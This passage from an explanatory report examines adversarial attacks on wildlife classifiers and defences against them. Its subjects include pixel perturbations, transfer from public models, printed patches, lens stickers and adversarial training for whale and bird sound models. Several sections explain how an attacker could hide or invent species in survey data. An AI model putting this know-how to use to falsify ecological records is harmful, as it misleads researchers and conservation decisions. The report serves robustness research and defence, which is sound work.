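The paper plots these scores for groups of models rather than listing them. Only adversarial training (training on attacked images) consistently made the iWildCam classifiers more robust, but it somewhat reduced their accuracy on unaltered images. Combining the outputs of several models also helped, as did randomly altering the training images in the best runs. Corso and colleagues think the camera-trap and satellite classifiers were easier to attack than the cancer classifier because they had more categories, and therefore more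 boundaries that a small change could cross. If they are right, SpeciesNet's 2,498 categories would be a disadvantage, although rollup would turn some of the resulting errors into vague labels.

Their results also bear on whether a classifier that does badly at new sites is easy to attack. They compared five measures of reliability, including robustness to attack and the share of accuracy that a model kept under distribution shift. For iWildCam, they averaged the share of accuracy kept over two sets of unfamiliar cameras and one set of artificially degraded images. Most pairs of measures were nearly unrelated, with R² below 0.2, so one measure explained less than a fifth of the variation in the other. The exceptions they name do not include robustness to attack and accuracy kept under shift on iWildCam.

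So an ecologist probably can't use accuracy at new sites to judge how well a classifier would withstand an attack. The evidence is not conclusive, because 128 images give only a rough estimate of robust accuracy. If a model's true robust accuracy were 50%, the measured figure could easily be off by eight percentage points, and such noise weakens any correlation. The benchmark's classifiers also took whole photographs as input, whereas in most current systems a detector crops out the animal before it is classified.

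### Attacks on general image classifiers

Actual error rates under attack are available for classifiers of everyday objects. Sen and Dasgupta used the fast gradient sign method on three networks trained on ImageNet, which includes many animals among its 1,000 categories. They report how often each network's first answer was wrong:

| Network | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
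| ResNet-34 | 19.1% | 83.4% | 93.6% | 96.9% |
| GoogleNet | 25.3% | 82.8% | 91.1% | 95.4% |
| DenseNet-161 | 15.1% | 79.1% | 90.1% | 94.1% |

Sen and Dasgupta describe an ε of 0.02 as a change of about one brightness level out of 255, but it would be about five levels if brightness ran from 0 to 1. They probably added the change after the usual preparation for these networks, which divides each value by the typical spread of brightness in ImageNet, roughly 0.22. In that case, 0.02 is about one level and the 0.01 column represents about half a level. An ordinary image file cannot store half a level, so an attacker who has to save the picture would need a change of at least one full level.

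Raising the budget above about 0.05 made little difference, and DenseNet-161's error rate fell slightly as the budget rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Attacks that take a single large step have this weakness. Projected gradient descent would probably have pushed error rates closer to 100%.

Sen and Dasgupta also give results for four pictures of fish at ε = 0.02. DenseNet-161 labelled a tiger shark as a great white shark with 90% confidence, and a great white shark as a sea lion with 48%. In their table, GoogleNet still labelled the goldfish correctly, with 5.5% confidence, although their text says that no network named any of the four correctly. The other 11 of the 12 labels were wrong. Seven of those would pass the 43% cut-off from the Serengeti study, and four would pass the 65% cut-off of Wildlife Insights. Twelve labels are too few for a general estimate, and this attack is not specifically designed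 to produce a confident wrong answer. An attacker who needed one could keep taking steps until the confidence for the wrong species passed the cut-off.

Adversarially trained networks do much better under attack, though still far worse than on unaltered images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for publicly available, adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers on a sample of 1,000 images. Eleven of them were between 69.6% and 79.1% accurate on unaltered images. Under AutoAttack with ε = 4/255, their accuracy fell to between 38.8% and 53.6%. One network was 48.4% accurate under 100 steps of projected gradient descent but only 42.4% under AutoAttack, so a project that tried only the weaker attack would have overestimated the network's robustness.

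CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions, is closer to current wildlife models. It can sort photographs into categories that a user describes in words. BioCLIP 2, the model in Jeon and colleagues' study of 546 cameras, started from CLIP's weights and was trained further on images of living things (*BioCLIP 2*, 2025). In *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), the accuracy of one version of CLIP on ImageNet fell from 57.8% to 0.2% under attack. The paper's defence, which works while the model is in use, without retraining it, raised accuracy under attack to 43.6% but lowered accuracy on ordinary images to 53.4%.

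BioCLIP 2 probably still has this weakness, since there is no particular reason that training on more species photographs would make a model resistant to small pixel changes. But its weights are no longer CLIP's, so its robust accuracy could be quite different. The 0.2% figure also doesn't show how small a change would have been enough to cause the errors.

### Misleading pictures written as prompts

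Attackers can also mislead a classifier without altering an existing photograph. In *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024) searched for written descriptions that led an image generator to produce pictures an animal classifier misidentified. They mainly used Midjourney, a commercial generator whose inner workings they could not see.

Each description followed a template with gaps for details such as the animal's colour, posture, background and weather. For each of ten animals, most of them domestic, the team started with 20 random descriptions, generated pictures from each and measured how often the classifier was wrong. They then made new descriptions by swapping words between the more successful ones, with occasional random changes, for up to eight generations. To keep the animal recognisable, they also scored descriptions higher if CLIP rated their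 pictures a good match for a phrase such as "a photo of a cat".

The classifier, a ResNet101 trained on ImageNet, misclassified 84.7% of the final pictures, compared with 4.1% of pictures from plain requests for an image of the animal and 36.5% of those from randomly filled templates. Unusual scenes therefore caused many errors even without a search. The team then trained the classifier further on a more balanced set of animal photographs. This improved its accuracy on ordinary pictures but did not make it more resistant to the attack, where its error rate was 85.7%.

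Some of these errors may come from the image generator rather than the classifier. The team took the requested animal as the correct label, and the CLIP rating had little weight in the search, so a few pictures may have shown an animal that a person would also struggle to name. The words that caused errors are still informative. "Foggy", "humid" and "stretching" were among the most common, and Zhu and colleagues found the same weaknesses in real photographs. Camera traps also routinely photograph animals in fog and in odd postures.

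### Attacks made on a different model

A picture prepared on the public SpeciesNet may also fool a project's private, fine-tuned version. This is called transfer.

The leopard-and-serval classifier gives a rough idea of when transfer works. Suppose the private model has the same size of weights as the public one, but some have the opposite sign. If a share *q* of the signs agree, the attacker pushes that share of the pixels the right way and the rest the wrong way. The margin then moves by

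(2q − 1) × 150,528 × 0.001 × ε.

To overcome a margin of 1.0, about 92% of the signs must agree when ε = 2/255, 71% when ε = 4/255, and 61% when ε = 8/255. An attacker who knows little about the private model can therefore compensate with a larger change, but a person can see that change more easily. A lightly fine-tuned model probably shares much with its public parent, so it should be easier to attack than one trained from scratch.

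Real networks often share such weaknesses. As Sen and Dasgupta note, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found early on that one altered image often fools networks with different designs and training images. In *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness*, Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues (2023) reported that images altered by a method that needs only a model's output scores can also fool other models. Their software divides a picture into small squares and measures how far adding noise or blur to each one lowers the correct label's score. It then repeatedly adds distortion to the most sensitive squares and removes it from squares where it has little effect, until the label changes.

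Researchers used three ordinary networks to choose where to blur pictures, then tested the blurred pictures on ten other classifiers that were among the highest ranked for resisting image corruption. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. In every case but one, the targeted blur lowered accuracy at least as much as a standard set of untargeted distortions of roughly similar strength, and sometimes more than twice as much.

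Making a public model more robust could help attackers fool other models. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of 36 network designs and concluded that attacks developed on the robust versions work better against other models. If this also holds for wildlife models, a more robust public SpeciesNet would be safer for its own users but might expose projects that run a different classifier to stronger attacks.

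### Detectors, cropping, compression and bursts

In most of these experiments, the altered picture went straight into a classifier, whereas a camera-trap workflow first runs it through a detector and makes several changes to the file.

Detectors are harder to fool than classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) fooled two standard detectors, but they needed large changes to the images. They explain that a detector has to find its own box and places it imprecisely, which tends to disrupt a carefully aligned pattern. One of the two detectors was YOLO, and MegaDetector v5 uses a later model from the same family, YOLOv5. Several open repositories offer MegaDetector, according to *GreenCrossingAI* (2025), so an attacker could at least practise on an exact copy. MegaDetector's low cut-off would be an obstacle, because hiding a leopard at a cut-off of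 0.20 requires pushing the confidence of every box around it below 0.20.

SpeciesNet's rule for very confident blanks may let an attacker bypass the detector by raising the classifier's "blank" score above 0.99. Nobody seems to have tried this attack, which would take a larger pixel change than switching the label between leopard and serval.

Cropping and resizing would spoil an attack that didn't account for them. *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (2024) points out that classifiers need images of a fixed size, so the software has to resize each photograph or crop. If it shrinks a crop by averaging each block of four pixels into one, changes that brighten two of the four pixels and darken the other two by the same amount cancel out, while an equal change to all four gets through in full. An attacker who has the project's software can include the resizing step when calculating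 the gradient, and so choose changes that survive it. An attacker who doesn't know where the detector will place the box has to find a pattern that works for several slightly different crops, which generally requires larger pixel changes.

JPEG compression is a similar problem for the attacker. Camera traps usually store photographs as JPEG files, which describe each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns. The format rounds the strength of each pattern, and it rounds the fine ones most. This rounding can completely erase a change of one or two brightness levels that alternates from pixel to pixel, while a smoother change is more likely to survive. Because the camera has already compressed the picture, the attacker must compress the edited version again or save it in a format that might look out of place. An attacker with a copy of the model can save the altered file,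 check the label, and allow larger pixel changes if the model labels the animal a leopard again.

So none of these steps reliably stops an attacker who can test images on the whole workflow beforehand. They would work better against images prepared on a substitute model, or by someone who doesn't know the project's settings.

When a camera takes a burst of frames, hiding an animal is harder than inventing one. Suppose a camera takes three frames and an attack works on each with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The attack hides a leopard in all three frames only 73% of the time (0.9³ ≈ 0.73), and a single failure is enough to put the leopard in the survey table. Unless software or a person compares the frames, adding a false serval takes only one success, which is 99.9% likely. The attacker can improve the odds of hiding the leopard by checking each frame before replacing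 it. Lu and colleagues also found that their changes carried over well across sequences of frames when applied digitally, so one pattern might work for a whole burst.

### Would anyone with access to the files bother?

Eykholt and colleagues argue that research on these attacks assumes unrealistically capable attackers. Their main example is a published attack on a model that flags suspicious access to hospital records. The attacker is assumed to be a nurse or doctor with full knowledge of the model and much of the hospital's access log. Even in the version with partial knowledge, the attacker knows of tens of thousands of requests in a week, whereas a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140. The attack would realistically need help from technical staff, who could bypass the model altogether.

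Part of this objection does not apply to camera traps. The hospital's model was private, but anyone can download SpeciesNet and MegaDetector. Eykholt and colleagues also argue that attackers usually reveal themselves by sending a model many strange queries, but an attacker who practises on a downloaded copy sends the project none.

The rest of the objection applies fully. Someone who can overwrite the leopard photograph can also delete it, or replace it with an empty frame from the same camera, taken in similar light, with the timestamp changed to match. Replacing it requires no knowledge of neural networks and works on every model. It also fools people, whereas the pixel attack leaves the leopard visible to anyone who opens the file.

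Still, a subtle edit looks more like an accident than a replacement does. An auditor who finds a leopard filed under "blank" would naturally assume that the model missed it, as models often do. A missing file or a duplicated background is harder to explain. This might matter to a contractor who expects a spot check and has to hand over every photograph. For most other people with a reason to tamper, replacing the file is easier and probably safer.

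A project can guard against both by computing a checksum for each file as soon as someone reads the memory card. A checksum is a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, so it would reveal a later edit of even one brightness level. It cannot reveal earlier changes, including any made by the person who collected the card.

Researchers also have reasons to run these attacks even if no real attacker exists. Zhu and colleagues describe attacks as a way to find weaknesses and build more robust models, and Corso and colleagues include robustness to attack among their five measures of reliability. But Corso and colleagues also found that the measures are mostly unrelated, so a camera-trap classifier that withstands a pixel attack may still fail in an unfamiliar forest. The search through written descriptions is more useful to an ecologist for finding such failures, because it produces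 conditions such as fog that a project can look for in its own photographs and check by hand.

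## Physical changes to the scene or the camera lens

An attacker can alter the scene or the camera lens instead of the image file. A checksum cannot detect this, but the attacker has much less control over the pixels, because distance, light and the camera's optics all affect how a printed pattern appears in a photograph. There seem to be no physical tests on camera-trap models, so the closest evidence comes from tests on classifiers of everyday objects, general object detectors, vehicle detectors and a licence-plate reader.

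### Printed pictures

In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether small pixel changes survive printing and photography. They altered ImageNet pictures to fool Inception v3, a classifier whose weights they had. They printed both the altered and original pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone in ordinary indoor light, and ran the classifier on the photographs. They pointed the phone roughly straight at the page but did not otherwise control the angle or distance.

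They compared the fast gradient sign method with two methods that take many small steps. The "basic iterative" method works much like projected gradient descent, and the "least likely class" method moves the picture towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The table gives the classifier's accuracy for a budget of ε = 16 brightness levels, on 102 randomly chosen pictures per method. The last column gives the share of pictures that the classifier got right again after printing and photography, among those it got right at first and wrong after the alteration.

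| Method | Altered files | Photographs of altered prints | Photographs of unaltered prints | Attacks undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

The attack method that worked best on digital image files worked least well once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues think this is because iterative methods rely on subtler changes, which printing and photography are more likely to destroy. Smaller changes also survived less often. At ε = 4, photography undid 47% of even the fast gradient sign attacks.

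Choosing pictures with confident wrong labels did not help the iterative methods either. In a second experiment, the team printed only pictures whose altered files got a wrong label with at least 80% confidence. Photography undid 60% of the basic iterative attacks on these pictures, compared with 40% on random pictures. An attacker who raises the confidence of a wrong label to pass a project's cut-off may make the attack less likely to work after the picture is photographed.

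The team also applied some of the camera's effects to the image files one at a time. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the fast gradient sign and basic iterative attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression, which often occur together in camera-trap photographs, could each undo far more, up to 80–90% for the iterative methods.

The experiment has little direct bearing on wildlife surveys, because someone who wants the label "serval" can hold a printed photo of a serval up to the camera trap instead of an altered photo of a leopard. But it did show that an attack can still work after the image is photographed, even though the team had not adapted it to a camera.

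### Patches seen from a distance

A patch is a printed pattern that covers only part of the scene, but the attacker can change that part as much as they like. Tom Brown and colleagues introduced the idea in *Adversarial Patch* (2017), where a small printed patch next to an object made a classifier label the picture "toaster". They wrote that an attacker would not need to know the lighting, camera angle, type of classifier or other objects in the scene.

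Other researchers altered the object itself. *Adversarial camera stickers* (Li, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) mentions a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle, and stickers that made a classifier label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. It also cites a test by Lu and colleagues in which the altered stop signs did not fool standard detectors.

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports the most discouraging result for an attacker, from a desert in California. The researchers made patches to fool four versions of a standard detector, three of which they had trained further on overhead images. They first added the patches to image files and measured the detector's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises when the detector finds objects and falls when it draws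 false or badly placed boxes. On aerial photographs of cars, one version scored 0.45 without a patch. A large patch of random pixels lowered this to 0.27, partly by covering some of the picture, and an optimised patch of the same size lowered it to 0.00.

The team then printed the patches, some about 1.2 metres square, and attached them to a Jeep or laid them on the ground along its route. A drone filmed 22 videos, mostly from a height of about 120 metres. The researchers found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

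The printed patches did cause false detections in close-up phone photographs, and a patch also worked when the team pasted it digitally into a picture of the desert. The researchers suspect the main problem was that the prints were too small. At the scale of the satellite images they used to make one patch, that patch would have been 48 metres across on the ground, about 40 times the width of the print. In a digital example, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect completely.

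These results show that a patch can easily fail, but not that every patch would. The team optimised all but one of the patches at a single size, and the exception did no better. The detectors were also less than ideal, since the one for satellite images scored only 0.05 before any attack.

A printed pattern did work outdoors in a more favourable setting. In *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026) made a patterned border for one car's licence plate and tested it on an open-source plate reader whose weights they had. Unlike most of the desert patches, the border was optimised for views from many positions. They photographed the car in four kinds of light, from about 1.5 to 15 metres away and up to 6 metres to either side, and also from a drone at closer range.

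Overall, the border reduced the number of correct readings by 49%, and by 60% in full sun. Adding it digitally to photographs of the car reduced correct readings by 73%, so printing and photographing the border again weakened the attack. The plate reader did worse at longer distances, but the border's effect depended very little on distance or angle.

A pattern made for one flat object and one known model can therefore still work at different distances and angles. Kalidasu and Ganapathy do not claim that their pattern would work on another license plate, car or plate reader. An attacker targeting a wildlife classifier would have a harder task, because they could not attach a flat print to a wild leopard. The closest equivalents would be a pattern on a person's clothing or on an object left near a trail.

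### Colour, brightness and infrared light

In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) arranged a bottle, a cup, a potted plant and a few other objects in a room, and added a printed patch meant to stop the detector YOLOv3 from finding them. They varied the conditions around the patch one at a time.

Coloured light weakened the printed patch more than a digital test predicted. In one comparison, the detector's mean average precision was 0.40 with the printed patch under a coloured lamp, but only 0.14 when the team recreated the lamp's effect digitally as closely as they could. The printed patch failed across a range of hues from blue to violet, while changes in hue only slightly affected the digital one.

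The printed patch stopped working when parts of the picture were overexposed, but dimmer light made little difference. It still worked when turned about 40 degrees away from the camera, but failed when the team rotated it more than 20 degrees in its own plane, like a steering wheel. The patch also had to be fairly close to an object in the picture to hide it. In digital tests with the tennis racket, the effect disappeared at a gap of roughly 400 pixels.

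A camera trap supplies its own light at night, which can change a pattern's effect. When Kalidasu and Ganapathy photographed the car at night with a flash, their border increased the number of correct plate readings by 35%. The plate reflected the flash strongly and stood out from its surroundings, and the border apparently helped the software locate it. Animals do not reflect light like a licence plate, so the same reversal may not occur with wildlife, but the result shows that a pattern's effect under a flash can differ from its effect in daylight.

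Kalidasu and Ganapathy did not test infrared cameras. Many camera traps use an infrared flash at night and record in monochrome. This removes a pattern's colours and may change its contrast, because inks that look different in daylight can reflect infrared equally well. Physical attacks can still work in infrared. *Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems* (2024) reports successful attacks on detectors of people, although they failed at very short range. No comparable test on animals seems to exist.

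### A sticker on the lens

Li and colleagues attacked the camera instead of the scene. They printed small coloured dots on transparent film and placed it over the lens. The dots are much too close to the lens to be in focus, so each one appears in the picture as a faint, blurred spot. The researchers described its effect on a pixel as

x′ = (1 − α)x + αγ,

where *x* is the pixel's original value, γ is the spot's colour and α is its opacity at that point, between 0 and 1. If α is 0.3 and the spot has a brightness of 200, a value of 100 in a leopard's fur becomes 130, while a value of 200 stays the same. Because the spots are so blurred, they cannot reproduce the fine patterns of a digital attack.

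Each sticker had six dots and was meant to make the ResNet-50 classifier give one kind of object a particular wrong label. The team filmed the objects through the stickers from various angles and distances and ran the classifier on 1,000 frames per sticker.

| Object | Intended wrong label | Labelled correctly | Given the intended label | Given another label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | Computer mouse | 27.1% | 54.8% | 18.1% |
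| Keyboard | Space bar | 32.0% | 52.2% | 15.8% |
| Street sign | Guitar pick | 19.4% | 60.5% | 20.1% |
| Street sign | Envelope | 22.2% | 52.5% | 25.3% |
| Coffee mug | Candle | 33.0% | 42.7% | 24.3% |

On average, the classifier gave the intended wrong label in about 53% of frames. The 49.6% in the paper's abstract comes from a digital test with ten dots. Li and colleagues list no videos of the same objects without a sticker, so the table doesn't show how far accuracy fell, though ordinary errors would rarely lead the classifier to label a street sign as a guitar pick.

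The videos also covered only three kinds of object, so a digital test with 50 randomly chosen kinds is a better guide to how well the method works in general. In that test, simulated stickers lowered accuracy from 74% to 42% and produced the intended label 31% of the time.

A lens sticker would probably be less reliable on a camera trap because the images are cropped around each animal before classification. The sticker's spots stay in the same part of the frame wherever the animal is, so a leopard on the left might have two spots across its body while a leopard on the right has none. Resizing the crops would also change the size of the spots. The detector processes the whole frame, so it might be more vulnerable, but Li and colleagues tested only a classifier. Their stickers also relied on colour, which a monochrome night photograph would lose.

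A sticker might also be fairly easy to discover afterwards, because it leaves spots in the same places in every photograph once it is attached. Since most camera-trap photographs show no animals, a project could average many of them from before a given date, do the same for those after it, and compare the two averages for new blurred patches. This would also reveal dirt or water on the lens, which a technician would want to know about anyway.

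### Conditions at a working camera trap

Some features of camera traps would help an attacker. The cameras are unattended for long periods. *Survival analysis of wildlife cameras exposed to theft*, by Cardona, Brook and colleagues, describes a network of 564 sites in Tasmania that researchers visited only every four to six months. The cameras are also fixed, so an object left in view stays at the same distance and angle. This avoids much of the problem that probably made the desert patches fail.

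A pattern on clothing would not have this advantage, because its size in the picture changes as the wearer walks. Apparent size is roughly inversely proportional to distance from the camera, so someone who moved from 5.0 to 5.6 metres away would shrink to about 89.5% of their earlier size, the same reduction that disabled the patch in Hartnett and colleagues' example. A pattern designed for several distances might still work, as the licence-plate border did.

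The animals' movements are a larger obstacle, because an attacker can't choose where a leopard walks or whether it passes in strong sunlight or in the dark. An object beside the trail can't affect a classifier that receives cropped images unless it falls inside the animal's bounding box. It might still affect the detector, but Schack and colleagues' results suggest it would have to appear close to the animal.

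Some surveys also photograph each animal from more than one side. *Dingo movement depends on sex, social status and litter size* describes pairs of cameras that face each other across a trail and take bursts of three photographs. An object that hid a dingo from one camera might not hide it from the other camera's angle, and a sticker on one lens would not affect the other camera's pictures.

Little is known about how well such attacks would work in bad weather or over several months. The desert footage included glare, dust and trees that partly hid the Jeep, but Schack and colleagues worked indoors and say they left out weather and movement. None of the researchers reports leaving a pattern outside for a season, when rain could fade the ink and plants could grow over it. Vegetation is also a routine problem for the cameras. The Tasmanian researchers cleared it at each visit, and the dingo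 researchers moved cameras when it made a location unsuitable.

### Covering, moving or stealing the camera

As with image files, an attacker who can reach the camera usually has simpler methods. Hartnett and colleagues give the example of a stop sign, which someone could cover with a bag or knock over instead of putting a carefully designed sticker on it. Simple interference with camera traps is already common.

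Meek, Ballard and colleagues (2019) surveyed 407 people who used camera traps professionally in *Camera trap theft and vandalism*. Between 2010 and 2015, 309 of them lost about $1.48 million worth of equipment to theft and vandalism, or roughly $4,800 each. Respondents had tried camouflage, chains and security boxes, but these often failed. In Tasmania, thieves took 112 cameras in four years, 20% of those deployed. Risk was lower at sites far from towns, behind gates or on roads with less traffic.

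Camera theft can leave a small study with little data. *Human interference with wildlife surveys* (Flatt, Brumberg and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 cameras placed under road bridges in Costa Rica, with locks, metal cases and signs explaining the project. Thieves took 11, and one more broke. The remaining five recorded only two of the 23 wild land mammals known from the region, which the researchers attribute mainly to the thefts.

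These figures show that many people can reach a camera and are willing to interfere with it, but not that any of them meant to make a model misclassify images. Many thieves presumably wanted the camera itself or did not want to be photographed.

Covering, moving or stealing a camera has the same advantages over attacking the model as deleting or replacing a file, and it works in any light. But the interference is often obvious. A stolen camera leaves a gap in the data that an ecologist can allow for, even if nobody knows exactly when in the past few months it disappeared, as happened in Tasmania. A successful attack on the model would do more harm per camera, because the camera would seem to be working normally while the survey recorded no leopards.

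Some simple interference is hard to recognise. A camera someone has pushed slightly out of position looks much like one moved by the wind or an animal. Low counts are also weak evidence of tampering, because some cameras miss more animals than others. *Fox on the Run* (McHenry, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) compared three camera models in northern Scotland and found large differences in how well they detected wildlife, with cheaper models missing fast-moving predators.

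An attacker who wants to hide animals without arousing suspicion has little reason to choose a patch or lens sticker over covering or moving the camera. There is more reason to use one to add a false species, which covering or moving the camera can't do. But showing the camera a convincing picture or model of the animal would be simpler and might also fool a human reviewer.

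## Attack and defence experiments on whale and bird sound classifiers

The most detailed tests of defences for wildlife classifiers seem to have used sound rather than photographs. Ecologists leave microphones in forests and in the sea, and sort the recordings with neural networks similar to those used for camera-trap photographs. Software first turns each recording into a spectrogram, a picture with time on the horizontal axis and frequency, or pitch, on the vertical. It cuts the recording into short, overlapping slices and calculates how much energy each slice has at each frequency. More energy makes a brighter point, so a call that rises in pitch appears as a bright line sloping upwards. An image network can learn to recognise that line much as it learns a zebra's stripes, and the gradient methods that mislead photograph classifiers also work on networks that classify spectrograms.

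But changing a spectrogram is less realistic than changing a photograph. The software makes the spectrogram from the recording, so an attacker would normally have to find a sound that produces the altered spectrogram. Because the slices overlap, no sound could produce some altered spectrograms. The whale and bird experiments below changed the spectrograms directly, so they measure how fragile the classifiers are, but not how easily someone could fool them with sounds in the field.

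### Right whale calls

In *Adversarial attacks and defenses on neural network whale classifiers*, Kurtin and Yu attacked a network that detects the calls of North Atlantic right whales. They wrote this laboratory report in 2021 as high-school students in Texas, and it gives many results only as charts.

Their data were 30,000 two-second clips from ocean buoys, about 7,000 of which contained a call. They used AlexNet, a small image network from 2012, because larger networks memorised the training clips and did worse on new ones. AlexNet classified 92.5% of the test clips correctly. It found 87.4% of the calls, and 81.4% of its detections were real. Some of the apparent errors may be labelling mistakes, since two seconds is often too short to tell a right whale from a humpback, and the dataset's creators have said that some clips are mislabelled.

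The attacks included the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool, which finds the nearest boundary between "whale" and "no whale" and moves the spectrogram just across it. DeepFool did the most damage, although its changes were too small to notice. Most of the attacks made the network label more than half of the clips "no whale", an error that is as hard to notice as labelling a photo of an animal "blank".

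Kurtin and Yu also tried to fool the network without access to its weights. They ran 54,503 unlabelled clips through it, trained a substitute on its outputs, and attacked the substitute. Large changes made with the fast gradient sign method also fooled the original network, though less often than direct attacks did. DeepFool's changes, which moved a spectrogram barely past the substitute's decision boundary, had no effect on the original network, whose boundary was evidently in a different place. A project with a private classifier therefore has some protection against the subtlest attacks, but less against larger ones.

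The students tested two defences. The first blurred every spectrogram slightly before the network processed it, which averages out changes that vary sharply from one pixel to the next. This lowered accuracy on unaltered clips by less than 1%. The second was adversarial training, which reduced it by up to 6%. Using both gave the best results, with about 92% accuracy on unaltered clips and 86% under the largest attacks.

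The defended network's 86% accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because most clips contain no call and a program that always answered "no whale" would be right about 77% of the time. If all the network's errors were missed calls, it would be missing 60% of the calls. Kurtin and Yu also don't say whether their attacks took the blur into account. An attacker who knows about the blur can allow for it, just as attackers can allow for the resizing of a photograph.

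### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the loss low on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low even after an attacker has done as much damage as the budget allows:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max J(θ, x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i ]

As before, *x* is the picture, *y* its correct label, θ the weights and *J* the loss. The expression in square brackets is the attacker's problem, which is to find the change δ that raises the loss most. The software can't solve this exactly for a neural network, so it runs an attack and uses the result as an approximation. One training step goes like this:

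1. The software takes a small batch of labelled spectrograms.
2. It holds the weights fixed and changes each spectrogram, within the budget, to raise the loss.
3. It keeps the original labels, so that an altered whale call still counts as a whale call.
4. It calculates the loss on the altered spectrograms and adjusts the weights to lower it.

The network has now changed, so the software must generate new attacks for the next batch, which makes the method slow. An ordinary training step requires one gradient calculation per batch, while a step with a ten-step attack requires eleven. A network that would normally take a week to train could take about eleven weeks. Many researchers use a single-step attack instead, which only roughly doubles the computation but trains the network against weaker attacks.

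The loss of accuracy on ordinary recordings has a different cause. Suppose the songs of two warblers differ in one high band of the spectrogram, where the first species is brighter by 0.05 on average. An attacker with a perturbation limit of ε = 0.1 can erase or reverse this difference, so adversarial training teaches the network to ignore it. If the difference comes from the birds, the network loses a useful clue and will make more mistakes on ordinary recordings. But the difference may come from the microphones used to record each species, in which case ignoring it helps the network at new sites, where it would be misleading.

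### Bird classifiers in new places

Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, tested whether the second effect could outweigh the first. They used BirdSet, which has a large distribution shift between its training and test recordings. The training recordings come from Xeno-canto, a website where people share bird recordings, and typically feature one bird singing clearly. The test recordings, drawn from seven datasets, were made by fixed microphones and contain background noise and several species calling at once.

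The team trained ConvNeXt, a standard image network, and AudioProtoPNet, which uses ConvNeXt as its base. AudioProtoPNet compares parts of each spectrogram with prototypes, the typical patterns it has learned for each species, so a person can see which pattern led to an answer.

Their version of adversarial training differs from the basic recipe. Its loss has one part for errors on the unaltered spectrogram and another for differences between the network's outputs before and after the attack. The software also changes the network's weights slightly during training, to find weights that still work after small changes. To save time, the team used a single-step attack with ε = 0.1. They designed the attack to make the species labels wrong in one variant and to change the network's embedding in the other. The embedding is the internal description of the sound that the network uses to work out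 its answer.

The researchers measured performance by mean average precision. For each species, the network ranks all the clips by how confident it is that the species is present. The score is near 1 if the clips that really contain it are at the top, and every species counts equally in the average. The attacks used projected gradient descent with ten steps and full access to the weights of the trained network. Heinrich and colleagues express robustness as

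exp(1 − a/b),

where *a* is the mean average precision without an attack and *b* is the same measure under attack. This scale is hard to read, so the last two columns below convert it to the approximate share of the original precision that survives an attack on the labels.

| Network | Training | Precision on new recordings | Kept at ε = 0.001 | Kept at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | Ordinary | 0.38 | 84% | 20% |
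| ConvNeXt | Against embedding attacks | 0.39 | 86% | 24% |
| ConvNeXt | Against label attacks | 0.41 | 90% | 30% |
| AudioProtoPNet | Ordinary | 0.38 | 85% | 22% |
| AudioProtoPNet | Against embedding attacks | 0.41 | 87% | 29% |
| AudioProtoPNet | Against label attacks | 0.42 | 89% | 35% |

In this case, adversarial training improved both robustness and performance on unaltered recordings. The gain on unaltered recordings was modest, at most 0.04, or 10.5% of the starting value. It was largest on a difficult dataset with loud background noise and overlapping calls, where AudioProtoPNet went from 0.25 to 0.32. AudioProtoPNet did not improve on the easiest dataset, where it already scored 0.68.

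The gain in robustness is less useful in practice because even the best network kept only about a third of its precision at ε = 0.01, leaving it at roughly 0.15. The team had standardised the spectrograms, so this ε allows changes of up to one hundredth of a standard deviation. If the standard deviation were 10 decibels, that would be a tenth of a decibel, far too little for a person to hear. At ε = 0.05 and above, every network kept less than 18% of its precision, even though the team had trained the defended ones with ε = 0.1. The single-step attack used in training was probably too weak to prepare them for a ten-step attack.

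The defended networks held up much better against attacks on the embedding. At ε = 0.05, AudioProtoPNet kept about 20% of its precision with ordinary training and 63% after training against label attacks. The team also tried pushing recordings towards a randomly chosen prototype, which could give an expert a false explanation of the network's answer. A combined score for accuracy and resistance to this manipulation, from 0 to 1, rose from 0.27 to 0.65 at ε = 0.1. But the defence did little against the label attack, which an attacker who only wants a wrong species name would choose.

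These robustness figures come from a demanding test. The whole effect of adversarial training is in the model's weights, so an attacker who has the weights knows all they need to about the defence. A stronger set of attacks, such as AutoAttack, might still have lowered the figures further.

### Would camera-trap classifiers benefit?

There are several reasons to doubt that camera-trap classifiers would improve similarly, though it is reasonable to hope so because they also do worse at new sites and the bird networks were themselves image networks.

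The closest direct evidence, from Corso and colleagues' camera-trap models, points the other way, since adversarial training somewhat reduced their accuracy on unaltered images.

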